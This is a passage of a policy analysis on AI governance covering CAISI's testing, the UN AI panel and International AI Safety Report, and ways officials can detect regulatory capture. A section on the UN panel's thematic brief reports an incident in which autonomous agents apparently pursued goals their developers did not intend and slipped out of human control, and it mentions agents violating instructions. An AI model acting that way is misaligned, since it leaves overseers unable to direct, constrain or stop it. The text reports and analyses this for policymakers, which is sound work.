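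CAISI also relies on industry for some of its tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered around 67% correctly, and that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private, but Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. CAISI should therefore have people with no tie to Scale or Meta check the questions and the scoring.

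The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license the organisations that audit models. Either bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a statute that only listed its duties would not stop a president from dismissing its director or keeping its reports secret.

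Legislators could deal with those risks. They could give the director a fixed term and allow removal only for stated reasons, though a US president might challenge that in court. They could also require the institute to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, and to send the classified part to a legislative committee. A public list of the models each developer submitted, with the number of days allowed for testing, would make a refusal visible even where access stays voluntary. AISI and CAISI could also run the same test separately on a few models each year, so that each would know if the other withheld or softened its result.

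## Using international scientific assessments

Even two honest testing institutes can reach different results, and an official who has both must still decide what they show together. In a scientific assessment, an appointed panel of experts does this for a whole field, setting out what the research shows, where experts disagree and what is unknown. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report, which came out in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report that July. The obvious model for both is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), set up in 1988 to assess climate research for governments.

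### From studies to findings

An assessment starts with a mandate, which fixes the questions and often rules some out. Somebody then chooses the authors, who collect the studies, set aside the weak ones and draft statements that fit the rest. If two good studies conflict, the authors have to work out whether the studies measured different things or the question is still open. Reviewers look for missing studies and overstated conclusions, and the authors then state how sure they are of each finding.

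The IPCC has a formal method for stating confidence. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings into a level of confidence. When it can also estimate an outcome's probability, it uses a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Because confidence and probability are separate, scientists can have high confidence that something won't happen.

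Even this scale can be too coarse for a decision. The hypothetical $2 billion safeguard discussed earlier was worth adopting if the probability of harm was above 4%, and the probability of a "very unlikely" harm could be above or below that. The two AI reports have no fixed scale, so when the UN panel writes that "evidence is accumulating" of AI agents violating instructions, an official can't turn the phrase into a probability.

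| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report 2026 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Climate science, impacts and responses |
| Authors | The secretary-general proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them | A chair leads the writers, with an advisory panel that governments and international bodies nominate | Governments and observer organisations nominate, and an elected scientific bureau selects |
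| Review | Mostly internal for the first report | Outside reviewers, including some from AI companies | Successive rounds with outside experts and governments |
| Disagreement | "Broad consensus", without a record of who dissented | Described in the text; the chair has final responsibility | Described in the text and part of the confidence rating |
| Confidence | Ordinary words | Ordinary words | Fixed scales |
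| Do governments approve the text? | No | No | Yes, the summary line by line |

IPCC authors can refuse changes to the summary that contradict their chapters, and a government that has agreed to every line of the summary can't easily dispute the science afterwards. But governments can also have material deleted. In 2014 they removed figures on emissions by countries' income group from one summary, although the underlying chapter kept them. No government can delete findings from either AI report, but any government can say that it never agreed to them. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the problem is balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility. He warns that institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority.

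### The UN panel's members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, provides for one summary report a year, which informs policy without prescribing it, and for thematic briefs as needed. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest as candidates and throughout their terms.

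The UN General Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote in August 2025. Six months later, the United States demanded a vote on appointing the panel's members. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but was worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

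Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also complained that the selection was not transparent. The Inquirer reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, replied that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. This answers the worry that he simply picked allies, but outsiders still can't tell from it why these 40 people were chosen over the others.

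The members have 37 nationalities between them, with two people each from China, Germany and the United States. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says they come from academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. The two Americans are university professors, one of them retired. Joëlle Barral has worked at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The panel's report gives each member's country but not their employer, so readers have to look up employers themselves.

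Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. The members from Latvia and Senegal, for example, have both taught at Princeton.

The resolution restricts the panel to non-military AI. The panel takes this to exclude even military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. If a defence minister finds nothing in the report about state weapons programmes, that is no reassurance, because the panel was not allowed to examine them. The panel may also be temporary. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms on which it operates during the session that begins in September 2027, before its members finish serving in February 2029.

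### The questions the panel could not answer

The page on evidence gaps may be the most useful one in the July report for a legislator. It lists seven areas in which the United Nations panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The first two columns below summarise that list, and the third gives possible sources of the missing evidence.

| Area | What the panel could not establish | Possible source |
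|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up to gains for the whole economy | Statistical offices, with usage data from developers |
| Jobs | The shape of the effects, including for people early in their careers | Statistical offices and employers |
| Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors | How large the risk is, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic | Laboratory trials and state testing institutes |
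| Environment | The full cost in energy, water, emissions and waste | Developers and data-centre owners, using a common standard |
| Supply chain | The full impact, from mining to the disposal of hardware | Chip makers and data contractors |
| Governance | Whether existing rules and voluntary codes work | Regulators that measure results before and after a rule |
| Individuals and society | How people's separate uses of AI add up to effects on culture and civic life | Studies lasting years, with developers' logs |

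The panel calls the items on its list examples, so a subject's absence doesn't mean the panel is confident about it. For instance, the list doesn't include control of highly autonomous agents, though the panel writes elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking.

The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely include measures of their own effectiveness. A legislator arguing for a bill can therefore cite the panel as evidence that a risk exists, but hardly ever as evidence that a particular rule will reduce it.

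The panel still makes recommendations, for example that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that many of the panel's subjects, such as how states should attract investment or build computing capacity, are political, and that a promise of balance doesn't change this. He is right about those passages, but his objection applies much less to the list of gaps or to a finding that models give more unsafe answers in some languages than in English.

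### Geneva and the first thematic brief

According to the UN (2026), governments were to hear the report's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The resolution gave them no vote on the text. The dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, and governments start negotiating "common understandings" only around the second dialogue, in New York in 2027. The Geneva meeting was not set up to endorse the report, so an adviser shouldn't write that the world's governments endorsed it there.

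In the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." That may be good advice, but it is his own, and it depends on a judgement about trade-offs and acceptable risk that the panel has no mandate to make.

The panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack, on 21 September. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's argument. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system when three conditions held at once. The system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing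 in its surroundings prevents it from doing so. In his view, all three were present in the attack.

The brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a company's oversight failure as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. The panel did say the "immediate lesson" was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it called the agents' own goals the graver concern. A reader could accept every fact in the panel's brief and still consider the company's failure more serious. The ranking matters for policy because a careless company needs a penalty, while a flaw in how everyone trains agents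 needs research or a limit on training.

### Whose evidence is it?

The panel's review is largely independent, since neither the UN nor any government approves its findings. Guterres introduced the panel as "fully independent", but under the resolution it analyses existing research and has no power to demand data. When the only research on a question comes from a developer, the panel has to use that research or leave the question out.

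The July report's page on dangerous cyber capabilities shows how this works. Most of the page describes what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, including finding a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The main sources it cites are Anthropic's announcement and a blog post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla is the better witness, because its own engineers had to fix what the model found. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. (The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but going from 30 to 423 is an increase of about 1,300%.)

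The thematic brief also relies on company records. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the panel reported that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published the same figures in August after reading OpenAI's records. The brief is useful as a second opinion on what the figures mean, but it does not independently confirm them.

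The IPCC can't compel anyone to hand over data either. It needs that power less, because public weather services, space agencies and universities collect most climate data, and a sceptic can download the temperature records and redo the analysis. Nobody outside OpenAI can redo an analysis of the agents' messages.

Repeated citation can make one measurement look like several. The July report's reference list includes the International AI Safety Report under two numbers. So if a minister quotes both reports, a company's single test may seem to have three or four sources. The panel could reduce this problem with little effort by marking every finding that depends only on a developer's own results. Until it does, an adviser has to trace the references back to whoever ran the test.

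An assessment is still worth having despite these limits. A ministry in a small country could not read and compare several hundred papers itself. A company's claim is also more useful once 40 critical readers have reviewed it than it is in a press release, as long as nobody mistakes their review for a new test.

### Speed

The IPCC took about eight years to complete its sixth round of assessments, finishing in 2023. That pace would be too slow for AI. If the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, a year-old assessment describes systems that could handle tasks only an eighth to a third as long as today's systems can. When asked in February 2026 what had changed since the previous year's Safety Report, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level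 Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It worked fast enough to include models from April, but the report contains mistakes that a longer review would probably have caught. For example, the panel writes in the summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. Later in the report, it gives the figure as roughly 60%, makes the comparison with 1940, and limits the claim to the United States.

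Another slip could mislead a finance ministry. The panel cites a survey of forecasts to put AI's contribution to US productivity growth at about 1.2% a year by 2030, but its footnote gives 1.2% as the forecast for all productivity growth, only part of which would come from AI.

Short briefs on single events are a good way to publish assessments faster. The brief on Hugging Face came out 26 days after the investigators' reports. Some questions need faster assessments than others. An annual report is adequate for learning how AI affects schools, but an official who needs to know what the newest model can do to a hospital's network should consult a testing institute.

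### Selection, industry and consensus

Some critics think the panel has the wrong members. Governments chose them, and Lovelace warned of influence by authoritarian regimes. The cap of two members per nationality limits this risk, since no country can supply more than a twentieth of the panel. But it doesn't limit how many members share a professional outlook, such as computer scientists who have spent their careers on the same kind of model.

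Financial ties are another concern. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. This is one outlet's claim, and a tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding. The panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The resolution requires the UN to publish donations, but not the conflicts of interest that members must disclose. Publishing those disclosures would let readers judge allegations like this one.

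International assessments should keep some people with industry experience, because few other people have seen a frontier model in training. The reviewers for the International AI Safety Report have included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, who can spot technical errors that an academic would miss. Even the IPCC has had an ExxonMobil scientist among its lead authors. People from industry can correct a description of their employer's model, but somebody else should judge whether that model is safe.

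False consensus is harder to deal with. The UN panel states that its report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. A rule like this is unavoidable. If each member rejected just 5% of the findings, independently of the others, only about one in five would accept every finding in a set of 30. But the panel doesn't record which findings members rejected, or how many members rejected them, so readers can't tell a finding that all 40 members support from one that 25 support and 15 merely tolerate.

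Seeking agreement can also obscure the worst case. In 2007 the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century. This range excluded the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow much faster, because the research did not yet allow an estimate. Anyone who missed that caveat would have taken 59 centimetres as the upper limit. For AI, the panel could publish signed dissents, as judges do. A page or two would be enough to show a government which findings a serious opponent could attack.

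### Two findings, taken apart

An adviser who wants to cite an assessment can classify each claim as established, disputed among experts or unknown. The UN panel's treatment of elections is a good test because the panel states the same claim more carefully the second time. Early in the report, it writes of "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes" (realistic fake recordings or images). About 15 pages later, it says that some experts link recent cases to AI interference, others contest this, and the role of AI in Romania's annulled presidential election is still in legal dispute.

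The experimental evidence is stronger. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and one model tuned for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. These are the largest effects, not typical ones. The volunteers also knew they were in a study, or at least were paying attention, which voters often aren't. It is unknown whether such shifts last until polling day or add up across an electorate. The panel lists how individual conversations affect civic life among the gaps in the evidence.

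An adviser could fairly write: "In experiments, chatbots tuned to persuade can change voters' stated views. Experts dispute whether AI has decided a real election, and nobody has measured the effect across an electorate." That evidence is enough to justify requiring political chatbots to identify themselves, which is a light burden, but it is weak support for annulling an election result.

The International AI Safety Report establishes that models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The safeguards were a precaution taken under uncertainty, and people who cite them as proof of danger are claiming more than the companies did.

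Experts dispute how much good instructions help someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle the dispute. It is also unknown how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds attackers back. The UN panel kept the whole question on its list of gaps five months later.

The adviser might then write, "Current models can explain dangerous laboratory work. It is disputed whether they enable a novice to do it, and the best trial used models from mid-2025." The date belongs there because the minister may read this a year later, when the models in use will differ from those tested.

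## Detecting capture by companies and powerful governments

Even an accurate claim can lead to a rule that mainly serves whoever supplied the claim. Regulatory capture happens when the regulated intentionally steer public rules away from the public interest and towards their own interests. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* gives a similar definition by two Harvard professors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who add that the steering has to be consistent or repeated, so one bad rule is not enough.

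If a company persuades an official with good evidence and the resulting rule serves the public, that is influence but not capture. A rule that fails because officials misunderstood the technology is not capture either, since no company caused the failure. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds that some industry participation is desirable, especially when it gives regulators expertise they lack.

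A rule that suits a company is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that generations of researchers have found correlations between what industries wanted and what agencies did, but few have shown that capture was the cause. The agency may have been representing a group it ought to represent, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing. Suppose a developer with excellent security supports a rule that requires it. The rule would burden the developer's rivals and also make dangerous models harder to steal, and the developer's support doesn't reveal which of these effects it cares about.

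The public interest is also hard to define. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong, and suggests defining the public interest by the intent of the statute that an agency is carrying out. This benchmark is less useful for frontier AI, because legislators are still writing many of the statutes. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. An official should therefore write down a rule's purpose before asking whether a company has diverted it from that purpose.

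A captured rule can be too strict or too weak. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms want strict rules that keep out competitors. Most of the experts worried instead about weak rules or none, and only three interviews covered the use of rules against competitors. In early 2024, one expert thought developers had no reason to seek such protection because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That argument is weaker now, since by late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for tighter rules.

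*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors, and that many other groups could try to sway an AI regulator. AI might threaten the incomes of lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies. The warning is fair, because a rule that banned AI legal advice mainly to protect lawyers' fees would also sacrifice the public interest, even though the group it served was outside the AI industry.

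### How companies influence the rules

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024 about which channels of industry influence mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A company presents its own safety policy as the model for a law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
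| Influence on academia | 10 | Grants, professorships and shared computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people who build the technology |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Favourable coverage of a company's position |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | More comments than an agency can assess |
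| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down a standards body |

These counts show which channels experts consider important, but they don't measure how much each one changes the rules. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking, which may have prompted some answers. Nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models took part. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy.

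Information capture works through control of the technical information a regulator relies on. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one form, in which well-resourced companies submit so much complicated material that officials and other groups can't keep up. AI companies seem to gain more by withholding information, which came up in nine interviews, while overload came up in only one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and information asymmetry all make capture more likely, and that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the companies for expertise.

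Companies can also influence what officials debate. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Another expert said that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, in effect set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Legislators may have copied the practice because it was sensible, so an official checking for capture should look for duties in the law that no leading developer was already meeting. If there are none, the law may do little except make smaller rivals do what the leading developers already do.

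Research funding can skew the evidence without corrupting anyone. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for one. That doesn't show any of them changed a finding. But a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Suppose 100 honest researchers are evenly split on whether a type of model is dangerous, and a company funds 40 of those who think it is safe and 10 of those who don't. If funded researchers publish three papers a year and the others publish one, those who think the model is safe will write 130 of the year's 200 papers. An official who counted papers would find 65% on one side, even though the researchers are evenly split.

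Control of data and computing power has a similar effect. Universities can't afford to train or study the largest models alone, so academics often need a company's help. One expert expected this to produce research useful to whoever owns the computers. The evidence for this effect is mostly descriptive, because nobody can observe the studies researchers gave up on.

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures don't measure whether the lobbying succeeded. A more useful sign of trouble is a company that changes its position depending on the audience. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive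 in private. Officials can catch this by recording what each company asks for in meetings and comparing it with the company's published position.

The evidence of capture is weakest for standards bodies. One expert suggested, without giving proof, that companies could be deliberately delaying the groups that write AI standards. These groups still deserve attention because laws often rely on their standards. California will require AI auditors to follow written procedures that refer to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and NIST, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The committees that write these standards could therefore largely determine what an audit covers.

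The evidence on staff moving between government and companies consists mostly of individual cases. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Neither case shows what the rules would otherwise have been. The experts disagreed about whether such moves were already a serious problem, though some expected them to become one once there were rules to interpret.

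Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view than most of these experts. They analysed news articles published around major international AI events and identified 27 patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The list helps officials know what to look for. But journalists write about conflict more often than routine cooperation, and a news story about lobbying rarely shows that the lobbying changed a rule, let alone that the change harmed the public. Many of the cases would probably not meet Carpenter's standard of proof.

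### The evidence in 2,664 public comments

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it and consider the comments before finalizing it. The comments are an obvious place to check whether companies swamp regulators with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 40 dockets, the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information, from ten federal agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

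These dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded 10,452 that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and a few other files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations. In a test set, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations that people had marked by hand. They then compared types of commenter using a regression that controlled for comment length and accounted for organisations that commented several times.

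| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of equal length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Business | 1 | |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

A business comment of average length contained about four citations, and a university comment of the same length would have contained between nine and ten. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research at roughly eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Companies may therefore be leaving the formal argument to their associations, and an official who reads only a company's own comment could miss the stronger part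 of its case.

Preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 41.9% of the research citations. No type of commenter relied on them significantly more than another, after adjusting for comment length and differences between organisations. AI researchers routinely publish preprints, and 43.5% of those cited later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. A regulator would lose much of the recent evidence by ignoring preprints, but it needs somebody to check the ones it accepts.

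More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work. 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations, averaging about 55 each, compared with about two for everyone else. The 38 comprised 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Some may have cited themselves more because they wrote more, but organisations still differed widely in how often they cited themselves after the researchers adjusted for length and total citations.

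Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. If companies did this by overwhelming regulators with technical literature, their comments should contain more citations than others, but they contain fewer. An earlier study of the food industry had led the researchers to expect that businesses would be unusually likely to cite themselves, but they weren't. The researchers see a greater risk in the small group of organisations, of several types, that repeatedly submit their own evidence.

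The paper's discussion section says that business commenters cite their own research most often, but its table shows that 15.6% of the research papers businesses cited were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. Businesses' self-cited papers were more often preprints, though, at 64.1% compared with 38.5% for universities. The researchers treat this as a lead for further study, since it rests on only 117 citations.

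The biggest limitation is that the study counts citations, and a company has nothing to cite when it uses information that only it holds. A developer might write, without giving a source, that a proposed test would cost $40 million and delay a release by three months. If the agency believes this and can't check it, the company has controlled the information that mattered, but the study would record a comment with no citations. Finding few citations from businesses therefore doesn't rule out this kind of information capture, which is the kind that matters most for frontier AI.

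The "business" category is also broad. It includes any company that commented on AI, so a few frontier developers could behave quite differently from the average without affecting the result much. The researchers also left out additional attachments, where a company might put a long technical report. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so including them would probably not have changed the totals much. The results table for one of the main models lists 26 dockets instead of 40, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

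The researchers also did not record how commenters used each citation or what effect it had. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen a decision-maker's choices, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a group can cite a statute, a newspaper and ten papers in support of a single conclusion. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation, so they had no final rule to compare with commenters' requests.

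Research on other US rules suggests that an official can't judge influence from the agency's replies either. Tran and colleagues summarise work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a comment at length so that a court will see they considered it. A useful study of AI rules would compare each rule before and after the comments and check whether evidence supported the changes that companies won.

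### Capture by governments

Governments can also steer AI rules towards their own interests, but the usual definition of capture covers only influence by the regulated industry. Countries that host frontier developers have the most scope to do this because they can decide who gets access to a model, classify what they learn about it, and promote technical standards that suit their own companies.

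All three have plausible justifications. The United States may have been keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers when it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and classified its cyber benchmark. Carpenter's caution applies here too, because a restriction that benefits the host country may also benefit everyone else. An official abroad can ask whether the secrecy is wider than the danger requires. It would be if it covered even a model's success rate in a simulated attack, which the UK publishes for some models.

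Countries without the best-known AI developers can also have power over AI. Single companies, including ASML in Europe and TSMC in East Asia, hold at least 80% of the world market at several steps of the chip supply chain, according to the United Nations panel. A government that hosts one of them can put pressure on countries that need chips. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but a country that uses them still has to accept the developer's training choices.

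The United Nations panel also reports that 118 countries, about three fifths of the world's total and mostly in the global South, are not engaged in the major discussions on AI governance. This doesn't prove that anyone shut them out, since a small foreign ministry may have had more urgent work. Nor does it show that they would have asked for different rules. But the discussions are likely to miss problems that arise mainly in the countries that are absent. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Safeguards designed around English-language email fraud might not detect it, and the people who know this often don't take part in the discussions.

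Companies and host governments sometimes want the same thing, which makes capture harder to detect. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies regularly tell US policymakers that regulation would make the country lose an arms race with China. They also said lobbyists in Europe appeal to national interests on behalf of local firms. An official can test such an argument by imagining that it came from a foreign rival. If the rule would be reasonable for the rival, the national interest is probably not the real reason to spare the local company.

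Governments also set agendas through language. President Trump ordered US diplomats to use the term "super intelligence", and Governor Newsom responded by requiring California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. A discussion of superintelligence is likely to focus on future systems and national power, while one about artificial intelligence can more easily include the chatbots and hiring software people use now.

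### Philanthropic funders and advocacy groups

A few wealthy donors may also shape the evidence on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, helped pay for fellows who worked on technology policy in congressional offices. Some of the independent evaluators that governments rely on also depend on donations. Critics suspect that such funding leads officials to overestimate extreme risks and spend less time addressing discrimination or job losses.

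Foundations usually don't profit from a rule as a regulated company can, so their influence falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition. It would fit the broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that *Law Proofing the Future* cites, which covers special interests of any kind. A donor can be sincere and still fund only people who share a mistaken assumption. Donors may also have investments in AI companies, and then the usual suspicion about financial motives applies to them too.

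Shared funding matters most when officials count how many groups agree. Groups that share a funder, methods and friends may make correlated errors when they estimate the same risk. If *n* estimates have errors of similar size, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. For ten groups and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Ten submissions from linked advocacy groups, or from companies in the same trade association, may therefore deserve only about as much weight as two independent ones.

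The evidence doesn't favour either side of the argument. Civil society organisations were the largest group among the 38 heaviest self-citers in the public-comments study, but industry employed most of the AI lobbyists. Philanthropic money is more likely to dominate a small field, such as research on whether AI systems could escape human control, than AI policy as a whole. Officials should ask every group that submits evidence to name its main funders, and look for someone independent of both the group and its funders who has checked the central claims.

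### A test for a draft rule

An official can look for capture by listing each factual claim that a draft rule depends on and asking four questions about it:

- Who supplied the claim?
- Who checked it without depending on the supplier?
- Who gains if officials accept it?
- Which alternatives did the drafters reject, and why?

A rule deserves a closer look if it relies on a claim from someone who gains from the rule, nobody else has checked the claim, and the drafters gave no reason for rejecting a stricter or looser option. One of these signs alone means little, because companies are often the first to know something and can be right about it.

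California's SB 813, a bill on private verifiers, is a good test case. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 along with AB 1405, which covers registering auditors. Audits remain voluntary, but according to Mondaq, having one can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm.

| Claim behind the law | Who supplied it | Who checked it | Who gains | Main alternative |
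|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not be the only judges of their own systems | The governor's expert group, among others | Researchers who have studied auditing in other industries | The public and audit firms | Continued self-assessment |
| Enough companies will choose to be audited | The official should trace this in the bill's files | Nobody can until the scheme is running | Companies that prefer not to be audited | Compulsory audits |
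| Reduced liability is a fair reward for an audit | The official should trace this too | Courts, but only after someone has been harmed | Audited companies, possibly at the expense of injured people | Audits with no effect on liability |
| Conflict-of-interest rules will keep auditors honest | AB 1405's drafters | The Gujarat pollution experiment gives reason for doubt | Audit firms and their clients | A public body assigns and pays the auditor |

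The claim about self-assessment is well supported. SB 813's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, says the law implements a main recommendation of the governor's expert committee, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. A sponsor has an interest in saying so, but outside experts did recommend independent assessment. Fei-Fei Li, one of the committee's leaders, also co-founded the AI company World Labs and was among the five authors whose undisclosed ties Casper and colleagues criticised. That is a reason to check the committee's claims, but people with no such ties also support this one.

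An official should look hardest at the liability term. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and an audit lowers the chance to 8%. The audit saves the developer an expected $20 million. If it costs $5 million, the developer has an expected net gain of $15 million even if its model becomes no safer. The term might still benefit the public by persuading companies to accept audits they would otherwise refuse. To find out, the official would compare successive versions of the bill, see who requested each change to the liability term, and ask whether anyone estimated how many companies would accept an audit without it.

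AB 1405 bars auditors from working where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, from evaluating their own earlier work, and from assigning people who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client company for the subject of the audit. These rules are useful, but they presumably don't treat the audit fee as a forbidden interest, because if they did, no company could hire an auditor. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them.

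OpenAI's and Anthropic's support is weak evidence about capture. Both companies already worked with outside evaluators, so a voluntary scheme would be easier for them than for a rival that had none. They may also believe that audits make AI safer. It would be more informative to know whether they would accept a compulsory audit by someone they hadn't chosen.

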